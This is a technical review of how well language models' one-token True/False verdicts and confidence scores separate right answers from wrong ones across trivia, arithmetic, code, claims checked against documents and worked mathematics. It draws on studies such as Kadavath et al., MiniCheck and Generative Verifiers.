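Whether two earlier studies support the hypothesis depends on which figures are compared. Phalod's AUROC of 0.886 for verdicts on difficult science questions is higher than the pooled 0.755 that Campos and colleagues found on programs, which seems to support it. But Phalod's TruthfulQA figure of 0.667 is lower than 0.755 and would reverse the conclusion. The studies also used different models, prompts and score formulas.

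A better test keeps the model and the prompt fixed and changes only the task. Fixing the model matters because the same score can mean different things for different models. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) collected answers and stated confidences from 18 models. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model was right and another wrong on the same task, the more confident one was right less than half the time. These confidences were stated in words, not taken from one-token verdicts, but token probabilities from two models may be no easier to compare.

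### Five tasks and one prompt

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) and made this kind of comparison. Its four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, were trained only to predict text, about a tenth of it code. The models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but few studies cover as wide a range of tasks. The last column of the table shows how the distinction between readable and computed correctness applies to each of the five tasks.

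| Task | Output to judge | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | short answer to a trivia question | recall a fact |
| Lambada | missing word in a passage | read the passage |
| Arithmetic | bare number | work out the result |
| GSM8k | written solution to a school word problem | check the written steps |
| Codex HumanEval | Python function | work out what the code does |

The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The team then reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two options.

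They first tried this format on answers the model had not written. For each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they took the correct option and a random wrong one and asked the model for a verdict on each. The 52B model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

Self-verification was harder, since a model's own wrong answer is one it found plausible, whereas a random wrong option may be obviously wrong. Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge outputs from models of other sizes. Smaller models' outputs were always easier to judge, and larger models were better judges. Scores will therefore tend to be better when a strong model judges a weak model's outputs than when it judges its own.

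### Better calibration from examples

With a fixed prompt containing six hand-written examples, which the paper calls zero-shot, the verdicts were poorly calibrated, with probabilities typically close to 0.5. Twenty examples from the benchmark itself made them reasonably well calibrated, and seemed to help calibration more than AUROC. One plausible reason is that answers marked true or false show the model roughly how often answers on that task are correct, which can move all the scores up or down without changing their order.

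With the six-example prompt, almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5, right or wrong, so a filter set at 0.5 would have accepted nearly all of them. The 52B model's scores still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, so a higher threshold could have worked.

Kadavath and colleagues compared the accuracy of all outputs with the accuracy of those the model scored above 0.5. For the 52B model, outputs above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than outputs overall, and the gap grew with model size. They took this as a sign that models improve faster at verifying than at generating. But the gap depends on the base rate of correct outputs, so it can't show which task the verdict is most reliable on.

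Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three evaluations. Because the same temperature worked for all three, a developer may not need to tune it for every task. They warn that more intensive training could distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. Most of today's chat models have had such training, so the calibration results for the 2022 models may not carry over to them.

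### Where the five tasks differed

Appendix C of the paper charts the verdict results by task but doesn't tabulate the values, so the comparison between tasks is mostly qualitative. The tasks differed most clearly when the model saw five of its own answers to a question before judging one of them. This helped significantly on trivia, Lambada and arithmetic, but less on GSM8k and HumanEval.

The extra answers may help by showing the model which answer it gives most often. One example in the team's prompt asks for 33 + 4 and lists the answers 37, 37, 40, 36 and 37. A judge can pick out 37 as the most common answer without doing the addition. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so agreement between them is much harder to see. Kadavath and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that larger models often write diverse correct solutions to HumanEval problems. If this explanation is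 right, the extra answers let the model skip part of the calculation only when the answers are short.

On HumanEval and GSM8k, outputs scored above 0.5 were more often correct with the fixed prompt than with twenty examples. The team suggests this may be because the answers on those tasks are long. Twenty examples combined with the extra answers had the best Brier score on every task.

These differences do not fit the hypothesis well. Arithmetic answers have to be computed, but they behaved like trivia answers because they are short. GSM8k outputs include their working, which should make them easier to judge than bare results, yet they behaved like programs. Length fits the pattern at least as well as the number of unwritten steps does.

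The success on arithmetic is also less surprising given that the dataset mixes 19 kinds of problem, from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596. A model can recall the smallest sums, and it can raise its pooled AUROC just by scoring answers to small sums above answers to large products.

Another example from the team's prompt is a much better test, because a judge has to do most of the multiplication to reject the wrong answer. The proposed product of 33 and 849 is 28,347, and the verdict is False, since the correct product is 28,017. The proposed answer has the right last digit, is only about 1% too large, and is divisible by 33 (it equals 33 × 859).

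### P(IK) scores the question

The same paper introduces a second score, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and labelled each one right or wrong. They then fine-tuned the model with an extra output that predicts the share of right answers.

The paper does print AUROC values for P(IK), and a reader could easily mistake them for the reliability of verdicts. All of them are for the 52B model:

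| Task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions from GitHub | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The 0.987 for arithmetic is a score for P(IK), which only has to separate questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. In arithmetic, the number of digits predicts much of that difference. P(IK) also gives every answer to the same question the same score, so its within-problem AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The 0.987 is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the same score for verdicts, which would nearly refute it.

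P(IK) responds to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, adding a Wikipedia article that contained the answer raised it from 18% to 78%. On GSM8k, incorrect hints also raised it, but less than correct ones did. Only a small part of the score seems to be specific to the model. The team compared two 12B models, A and B, trained on different data. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B did.

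More recent work could cause the same confusion. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) test Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, code and factual questions under one protocol, but the model states its confidence before it answers, so the score resembles P(IK). *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) uses "P(True)" to mean the share of a model's sampled programs that pass the tests, which is a success rate that involves no judge.

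### Evidence from recent models

A short search found no P(True) figures from 2025 or 2026 that compare facts, mathematics and code, though it may well have missed some. The recent studies it found each cover part of the comparison.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design to this comparison. It tests 21 ways of measuring uncertainty on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, using Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two best methods overall measure agreement between several sampled answers. How well a method works depends on the type of task and on whether the model reasons before answering. This supports comparing tasks separately, but it does not show whether verdicts in particular get worse on computed answers. *TrAC* (2026) includes P(True) as a baseline on five mathematics benchmarks, a set of mixed reasoning tasks and graduate-level science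 questions, but not on trivia or code.

*Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results by domain for five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), a baseline called "verbal confidence" had an average AUROC of 0.452, slightly worse than guessing. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, it was 0.301, so wrong answers usually got higher confidence than right ones. The entropy of the models' token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.651 in the same domain, so those probabilities did contain information about correctness.

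The low score on mathematics fits the hypothesis, but the score on the paper's "reasoning" domain fits it less well. That domain combines CommonsenseQA, where a model should be able to judge most answers without calculating, with TheoremQA, where answers often require calculation. Verbal confidence scored an average of 0.459 there, almost the same as on mathematics. Easy verdicts on CommonsenseQA should have raised the average, unless the verdicts on TheoremQA were even worse than those on mathematics. Miao and colleagues use "verbal confidence" both for a confidence stated in words and for the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, so the baseline may not be a one-token verdict.

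*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It finds that the ratio of verifier accuracy to solver accuracy is higher on competition mathematics (AIME), GSM8K, logic formulas (3SAT) and Sudoku than on tests of knowledge. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as answering the question, whereas a model can check a finished Sudoku one row, column and box at a time. But the ratio can be high just because solving is difficult, so it doesn't show that verdicts on mathematics are more accurate than verdicts on facts. The result is also weak evidence about one-token verdicts on bare answers, where the judge has no finished grid or written steps to check.

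### Confounds that remain within one model

Even with the same model and prompt, the tasks differ in other ways. Answer length is the most obvious difference in the 2022 experiments, where results on the three short-answer tasks differed from those on the two long-answer tasks. An experimenter could separate the effects of length and computation by asking for verdicts on long sums with only the result shown, and on simple facts surrounded by several sentences of explanation.

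Base accuracy also varies widely between tasks. The smaller models of 2022 got almost every arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval problem wrong. A judge that always gives a score of 0 has a Brier score equal to the share of correct outputs, so on a task where 2% of outputs are correct, it gets an excellent 0.02 whichever outputs those are. Low accuracy has the opposite effect on an overconfident model's calibration error, which it makes worse. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 13.79% of the mathematics questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.77. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.9, which could look almost perfectly calibrated on a task with 90% accuracy.

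GSM8k and HumanEval have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have seen their problems and solutions in training. It could then recall whether a solution is correct instead of working it out, which would make judging these solutions more like judging trivia answers. New problems avoid this, but a fair comparison then also needs new trivia questions about facts the model has had a chance to learn.

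Label quality also differs from task to task. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) compares labels from a language model with labels from people on the same 455 TriviaQA questions. Replacing the model's labels with human ones raised the AUROC of a confidence score called "Is True" from 0.807 to 0.895 for one model and from 0.597 to 0.700 for another. The first increase is about two thirds of the gap between the science and code figures from Phalod and from Campos and colleagues. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* had three language models label the same answers to factual, commonsense and science questions. For one training method, the area under the risk-coverage curve ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 depending on the labeller, while the three training methods never differed by more than 0.05 under any one labeller.

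The correctness labels for mathematics and code can also be wrong. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) requires an exact string match on a set of difficult mathematics questions, so a correct answer written in another form can count as wrong. For code, it calculates AUROC with a cut-off at half of the tests, so a program that fails four tests out of ten counts as correct, and a judge that rightly rejects it gets a lower AUROC.

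## Verdicts on facts and on claims checked against a text

A model can judge a factual claim from memory, from a text in the prompt or from a reference answer in the prompt. Suppose the claim is that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1978. From memory, the model has to recall the year. With an article about the building, it has to find the date, and with the reference answer "1973", it only has to compare two numbers. None of this takes calculation, so under the hypothesis one-token verdicts should be accurate in all three cases. They often are, but the model can remember something false, an article can support a claim without stating it, and the model can overlook the reference answer.

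### Answers judged from memory

Phalod tests five small open models on multiple-choice questions. Phalod takes the option whose text has the highest average log-probability per token under the model as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write one itself. Phalod then gives the same model the question with that answer, and the model outputs a one-token verdict, True or False. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC of the verdict and of the two likelihood scores.

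| Benchmark | Model | Answers correct | Average likelihood | Verdict | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
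| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, the verdict ranked answers better than either likelihood for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over average likelihood was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). Verdicts from TinyLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B were near chance, but so were their answers, with chance at about 25% because most ARC questions have four options. A model that can't recall the right answer has little to check a proposed answer against. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was trained on the outputs of a model that reasons at length, and this protocol did not let it reason.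 That may explain its poor results, though Phalod did not test this.

On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B's verdict beat average likelihood by only 0.07 (interval 0.02 to 0.13). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's verdict did worse than average likelihood by 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.18), although the model answered more questions correctly on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge.

The difference matters for a system that can decline to answer. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B may be wrong on at most 10% of the questions it answers. On ARC-Challenge, it can then answer 46.3% of the questions if it uses the verdict to choose which ones to answer, 33.4% if it uses the summed likelihood, and 0.9% if it uses the average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it can answer 0.3% with the verdict and 11.8% with the summed likelihood. The summed likelihood also needs no second pass.

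The summed likelihood rates the options it ranks highest, while the verdict rates those with the highest average likelihood. These options can differ, so the last two columns do not compare scores for the same set of answers. The option with the highest average likelihood may also differ from the answer the model would give if asked directly. Some of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers may therefore be ones it would never have given, and those should be easy to reject. In that case, 0.886 overstates how well the model would judge answers it had written itself.

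On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B's verdict ranked answers better than the average likelihood did, but it was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.239 compared with 0.166.

### Why misconceptions defeat the verdict

TruthfulQA contains questions that many people would get wrong in the same way, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Training text repeats both the false answer, that you will get arthritis, and the true one. A model that learned the false answer will rely on it both to answer the question and to judge that answer.

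Correct guesses can lower a verdict's AUROC. Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each. It answers 100 correctly from facts it learned in training and guesses on the rest, getting 25 of them right. Its verdict confidence is high when the answer matches a fact it learned and low otherwise. The 75 wrong answers and the 25 correct guesses all get the low score, so the AUROC is 0.90.

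Now suppose that for 60 of the 100 questions whose correct answers the model has not learned, it has learned a common falsehood that is among the options. It picks the falsehood, and its verdict is yes. It guesses on the other 40 questions and gets 10 right. The model has learned as many correct answers as before, but the AUROC falls to 0.62 because the verdict can't reveal learned falsehoods, only missing answers. A weaker model that had learned only 20 correct answers and 100 falsehoods, and guessed on the other 80 questions, would have an AUROC of 0.44. TinyLlama's 0.363 on TruthfulQA could come about in this way.

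Phalod suggests something similar but calls it an interpretation, because the two benchmarks differ in several respects and the study does not isolate a cause. The result still fits poorly with the simple form of the hypothesis, because the verdict did worse on TruthfulQA, where many questions call only for recall, than on ARC-Challenge, where questions sometimes call for inference.

The wording of the prompt also mattered more on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge. When Phalod presented the task as auditing an answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, so its verdict went from doing worse than the average likelihood to doing slightly better. On ARC-Challenge, no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.026. Phalod tested only two prompts, which is too few to show which wording to use.

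### Factual questions in six languages

The multilingual study by Yeom and colleagues covers more models and lets them write their own answers. Ten open models answered 960 questions from each of three benchmarks, with every combination of six question languages and six requested answer languages. Each model then judged its answers under instructions in all six languages. The averages were:

| Benchmark | Answers correct | AUROC | Calibration error |
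|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.6% | 0.822 | 0.287 |
| LSQA | 51.1% | 0.799 | 0.270 |
| MMMLU | 52.3% | 0.691 | 0.369 |

LSQA's questions cover the history, geography, culture and celebrities of particular language communities. MMMLU is a translated multiple-choice exam, and a quarter of the selected questions are on science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

The models got fewer than a third of the TriviaQA answers right, yet their verdicts ranked answers best on this dataset. This fits the calculation above. A model that never learned who won a tournament will often produce a name it doesn't recognise as the answer, and a low score for that name is correct. So a model can know few of the answers and still judge well, as long as it has learned few false ones.

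The low AUROC on MMMLU fits the hypothesis if many of the science questions need calculation. But MMMLU answers also take a different form, an option letter with a short justification, and many of the translations are faulty. Reviewers found major defects in 38 of 144 audited MMMLU items, including fractions that had turned into dates, but in only one item on each of the other benchmarks. Yeom and colleagues warn that comparing the benchmarks does not identify the cause.

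In LSQA, verdicts were no better where the models answered more questions correctly. When the question and the requested answer were both in the language of the community the question was about, 60.8% of answers were correct and the AUROC was 0.797. When both were in the same language but not that community's, 51.4% were correct and the AUROC was 0.823, though the difference shrinks under another way of averaging. Calibration was poorer on Korean topics, where the models knew least. Only 32.8% of answers on these topics were correct, and the calibration error was 0.06 to 0.12 above the average for the other communities.

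As in Phalod's study, each model gave one answer per question in each setting. These AUROC values are therefore pooled across questions and do not measure how well the verdict would choose between several answers to the same question.

### Claims checked against a supplied text

When the prompt contains the evidence, a model's false memory should matter less. Systems that summarise documents or answer from search results produce many claims that a checker can compare with a source. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained small models to make this comparison. Each model scores whether a document supports a given sentence, without writing any reasoning. The score resembles verdict confidence, but it comes from a model trained for this one task.

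The training examples explain much of how the checkers work. One method of making them begins by splitting a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. If the fact is that a town's bridge is older than its station, the sentences might be "The bridge opened in 1890" and "The station opened in 1904." GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences and supports the claim, and a second version that leaves one sentence out and usually no longer supports it. A checker that only looks for words shared by the claim and the document can't tell the two versions apart.

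The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The best small checker, with 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the whole test set cost 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting each claim into single facts at test time, and accepting the claim only if every fact passed, did not reliably help. GPT-4 improved by 0.3 points, and the best small checker lost 1.4. This fits the account of unwritten steps, because a sentence with four facts requires four comparisons, but none depends on another's result, so splitting the sentence doesn't shorten the longest chain of dependent steps.

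Reported averages on LLM-AggreFact have risen only slightly since then. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which the benchmark's makers wrote when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was new, ranks a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck first. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, and *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model. The benchmark's makers have added an eleventh dataset, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2024.

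An average can hide large differences between datasets. In the *HalluGuard* results, Qwen3-32B scored 90.0% on one dataset and 60.2% on another. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the leaderboard's best score on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, is 76.45%, but the six systems with the highest overall averages score between 63.9% and 67.8% on that dataset.

A model with about 1 billion parameters can learn to check claims against a text without writing out its reasoning. *ThinknCheck* reports that a 1-billion-parameter model scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact after training on written reasoning, and the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model came close to that score without written reasoning. The *ThinknCheck* model scored only 57.5% after training on answers alone, but this may have more to do with what the training examples taught than with a limit on what a model can check without writing.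 Before either kind of training, asking the model to reason first lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%.

A good average score also did not guarantee good results on new material. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts, *ThinknCheck* scored 64.7% and MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, the score a checker would get by giving every claim the same answer.

### What the claim-checking datasets test

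In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined what it takes to check the claims in LLM-AggreFact. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples and kept the 24,100 in which its verdict matched the label. They reviewed 1,000 of these by hand and defined six types of reasoning based on them.

The most common way to check a claim, by far, was to find a passage that states or contradicts it. Step-by-step checking was the rarest, needed for at most about 0.9% of the examples in any dataset. Combining several pieces of information was also uncommon overall, but about half of the examples in AggreFact-CNN required it, which may partly explain why the leading systems do poorly on that dataset.

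These proportions are rough. Keeping only the examples that GPT-4o-mini judged correctly probably removed many of the hard ones, so the proportions likely understate how often the benchmark requires more than matching. The paper counts 27,988 cases of direct matching, which is more than the examples it kept, so the counts can't come from assigning one type to each kept example. The overall pattern still agrees with the scores. LLM-AggreFact mostly tests readable correctness, and good results on it are evidence about matching, not calculation.

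In one of the paper's examples, such a checker fails on a single unit conversion. The document gives water's boiling point as 212°F, and the claim is that water boils at 100°C. MiniCheck-7B rejected the claim. A smaller model that wrote out its reasoning accepted it, although it wrote that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F before converting correctly.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested claims based on GSM8K word problems, such as the claim that a woman earns $18 a day at a market. The document contains the numbers, but the checker has to calculate the result. A specialised 7-billion-parameter verifier, apparently MiniCheck-7B, performed close to chance on these claims. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis from supplied texts, since the format stays the same and calculation is the main thing added. But it does not show that the lack of written reasoning caused the failure, because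 their own verifier writes its reasoning first and also performed close to chance. That verifier has only 1 billion parameters, and arithmetic mistakes made up 43.2% of its errors on these claims.

### High confidence on wrong verdicts

*VERDI* tested whether the probability of the verdict token helps users identify which verdicts to doubt. The judges compared news summaries with their articles (SummEval) and claims with passages from Wikipedia (FEVER). For GPT-4.1-mini, at least 99% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. On FEVER, 95% of its wrong verdicts also had a probability above 0.999.

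The table gives the AUROC of the token's probability for separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Judge | SummEval | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.479 |

All three Qwen3.5 models scored below 0.5 on both datasets, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The largest did not do consistently better than the smallest.

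*VERDI* describes a judge that writes out its checks before giving a verdict, so these are not strictly one-token verdicts. (The paper's sample prompt is less clear, since it asks for "final_answer and analysis" in a structured format without specifying their order.) Once the analysis has concluded that the evidence supports a claim, "yes" is the only natural continuation. The probability of "yes" then mostly reflects what the model has just written, whether or not the analysis was right. A one-token verdict doesn't follow a written analysis, so its probabilities may be less extreme.

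The low AUROC values measure how well the probability of a judge's answer, whether "yes" or "no", indicates that the answer is right. They also do not mean that the judges performed worse than guessing. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9999 for nine out of ten supported claims and 0.0001 for nine out of ten unsupported ones, and is equally sure when it is wrong. Its verdicts are 90% accurate, and the probability of "yes" separates supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.90. But the probability of the answer it gives is always 0.9999, so that probability has an AUROC of 0.50 for finding the judge's mistakes.

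The same token probabilities were more useful on a set of company data, where GPT-4.1-mini checked text that a model had written from job postings and résumés. Its token probability had an AUROC of 0.912 when the question was whether the text made any claims about the candidate, and 0.716 when it was whether those claims were accurate. The first figure rests on only roughly six errors, because the judge was right on 98.7% of about 476 texts.

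### Judging with a reference answer

A judge whose prompt includes the reference answer, 28,017, can reject 28,347 as the product of 33 and 849 without multiplying, because the two numbers differ in the third digit.

A reference helps less when comparing it with the output takes more work. If the reference is 3/8 and the proposed answer is 0.375, the judge has to convert one into the other. A reference program may hardly help, because two correct programs can share almost no text, and showing that they behave alike can take as much tracing as checking the new one alone. Any mistake in the reference also carries over into the verdict.

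A model judge can make mistakes even when it only has to compare a response with a reference answer. Yeom and colleagues labelled responses with M-Prometheus-14B, which received the question, any answer options, the model's response and the reference answer, and gave a score from 1 to 5 instead of a one-token verdict. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.8% of TriviaQA responses and 81.6% of LSQA responses. On LSQA, it made most of its mistakes by rejecting correct answers.

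On MMMLU, the judge agreed with the reviewers on only 69.3% of responses. It accepted nearly half of those the reviewers had marked wrong, including 55 that chose the wrong option. A comparison of option letters, which replaced the judge's labels, matched the reviewers' view of the option in 98.1% of cases. The responses contained a justification as well as a letter, and a plausible justification may have swayed the judge, though the study does not test this. The study also does not run the judge without the reference, so these rates do not show how much the reference helped.

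Reference answers are mainly useful for labelling benchmarks and for training, where someone has already worked them out. A system that answers new questions usually has none to give its judge.

### When readable claims still get bad verdicts

Shared wording can mislead a judge even when the source is in the prompt. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common mistake of Rao and Callison-Burch's verifier was to accept claims that used the same words as the document but did not follow from it (5.3% of all examples). One claim about a football match used phrases from the report but said a manager had made a complaint that the report did not support. In another 4.6% of examples, the verifier failed to combine evidence from several sentences.

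The same verifier was often too strict on scientific claims. Of its errors on SciFact, 41.4% came from requiring explicit evidence for every part of a claim. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. Another 32.8% of the errors involved negation or time. This verifier writes its reasoning before it decides, so one-token verdicts may have a different mix of errors, but any judge would face these difficulties because they come from the texts.

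Verdicts can also be less accurate when an output contains many claims. On the company data in *VERDI*, GPT-4.1-mini judged the accuracy of claims correctly in 80.5% of texts when the prompt asked about the text as a whole, and in 88.1% when it had to list the claims and check them one by one. In *MiniCheck*, a similar method did not consistently improve verdicts on single sentences, perhaps because each contained only two to four facts.

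Changing only the language of the instruction can also reverse the verdict. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, a correct French answer received a verdict confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Such cases must be unusual, because the average AUROC varied by at most 0.02 between instruction languages, but a single low score is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

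A "No" can be unreliable just because most claims are true. On an October 2026 leaderboard that *GauntletScore* cites, hallucination rates in document summaries ran from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models of four large developers, including OpenAI and Google. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker correctly judges 77% of both supported and unsupported claims, roughly the balanced accuracy of the better systems on LLM-AggreFact. It rejects 77 unsupported claims and 207 supported ones, so nearly three out of four rejections are mistaken. Only 23 of the 716 claims it accepts are unsupported.

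## Verdicts on worked mathematics

Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. A model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82, and answered $82. All four equations are true, but the first mistakenly multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, and a judge can find that mistake only by comparing the equation with the question.

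Reading a worked solution is only sometimes enough to judge whether it is correct. Each line is easy to check, but a solution with no errors in its individual lines can still follow a plan that doesn't answer the question. A close reading of the question may reveal this. Otherwise, the judging model has to solve the problem itself and compare the results, which takes as much work as judging an answer given without any working.

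### Wrong solutions made of true equations

The duck problem comes from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, had LLaMA-2-7B-chat solve the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K in writing and used a computer algebra program to check every equation. The model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly. Of its failed first attempts, 67.1% contained no false equation. On the training questions, 47.5% of the failures came from a wrong plan or a misread question followed by correct arithmetic.

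Hegde then trained a detector to predict which answers were wrong. It used the share of equations that were true, whether the solution used the numbers in the question, whether it ever computed the quantity asked for, whether each step relied only on numbers already available, and the wording of the solution. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.741. It flagged about half of all wrong solutions and 18.3% of correct ones, but only 12% of solutions with a wrong plan, so it flagged these less often than correct solutions. It gave the duck solution a 0.581 probability of being wrong, below the 0.683 threshold for flagging.

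The detector is a small classifier rather than a language model, so one-token verdicts could score above 0.741. A language model also reads the question and may detect that eating eggs calls for subtraction. The result shows how much a judge would miss if it checked only the arithmetic. The proportions come from one weak model released in 2023, and a stronger model may make a different mix of errors.

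Hegde detected many of the wrong plans by testing each solution on a changed question. The method turns the solution into a short program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's output with the model's answer to the new question. If the eggs sell for $5, the duck program gives 205, but the model answered 450. Across the 847 questions where the test could be used, it rejected 81.4% of the solutions with a wrong plan or a misread question. It also rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions, largely because the model often got the changed question wrong. When the two results matched, 60.6% of the solutions were correct, compared with 31.6% of all 847. The test requires a whole new solution from the model, so it takes far more computation than a one-token verdict.

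Finding errors did little to raise accuracy. When the model tried the 540 flagged questions again, it repaired 12.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled 74.6% of the right ones. If N is the number of flagged answers, π the share of them that are wrong, R the repair rate and D the damage rate, the change in the number of correct answers is:

gain = N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

Retrying flagged answers produces a net gain only if π, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, is above D / (R + D). Here R is the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D is the share of correct answers that it damages. The threshold in this case is 85.9%. The detector's flags were right 87.6% of the time, so retrying gained 58 correct answers and lost 50. The same calculation applies to any system that retries when a one-token verdict is "No". With similar repair and damage rates, such a system would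 benefit only if fewer than about 14% of its "No" verdicts were wrong.

### A trained verdict with and without reasoning

The main historical comparison of direct and reasoned verdicts in mathematics is by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. They trained language models to judge solutions in two ways. The direct verifier reads the problem and the solution, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the verdict confidence:

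direct score = p(Yes | problem, solution, question)

The reasoned verifier first writes a rationale, a step-by-step check of the solution, and then answers the same question. Because a rationale can go wrong, the team sampled 32 of them and averaged the results:

reasoned score = (1/32) × Σ p(Yes | problem, solution, rationale i, question)

Suppose 24 of 32 rationales find the error in a wrong solution, and the probability of "Yes" after each is 0.02. The other 8 miss the error, and the probability after each is 0.98. The average is 0.26, so the score still indicates that the solution is wrong, even though a quarter of the checks failed.

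The verifiers were Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The direct verifier learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, each followed by the right verdict. The reasoned verifier also learned to write a rationale. Training both to write correct solutions as well improved their verdicts on every task, although too much of this training reduced the benefit.

Two of the tasks use lists of words. In one, a model joins the last letters, so "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" becomes "hlaa". In the other, it sorts the words alphabetically. One wrong solution puts "courage" before "cell" because it compares only the first letters. The verifiers were trained on lists of two to four words, then judged solutions for lists of six in letter-joining and five in sorting. A program wrote the training rationales, which go through the answer letter by letter or pair by pair and contain no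 errors.

The team trained verifiers on GSM8K and tested them on new GSM8K problems and on 500 problems from MATH, a set of harder competition questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions and the training rationales. For the rationales, its prompt included a correct solution to help it find mistakes, but the verifiers judged new solutions without one.

One GSM8K problem concerns a man who cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, less 20% for taking both. The solution being judged treats $10 as the price of the pair, takes off 20% to get $8, and gives his monthly savings as $42. The pair actually costs $16, so he saves $34. A conventional verifier, which outputs a score through a classifier instead of a word, gave the wrong solution 0.999, while the reasoned verifier gave it 0.0015.

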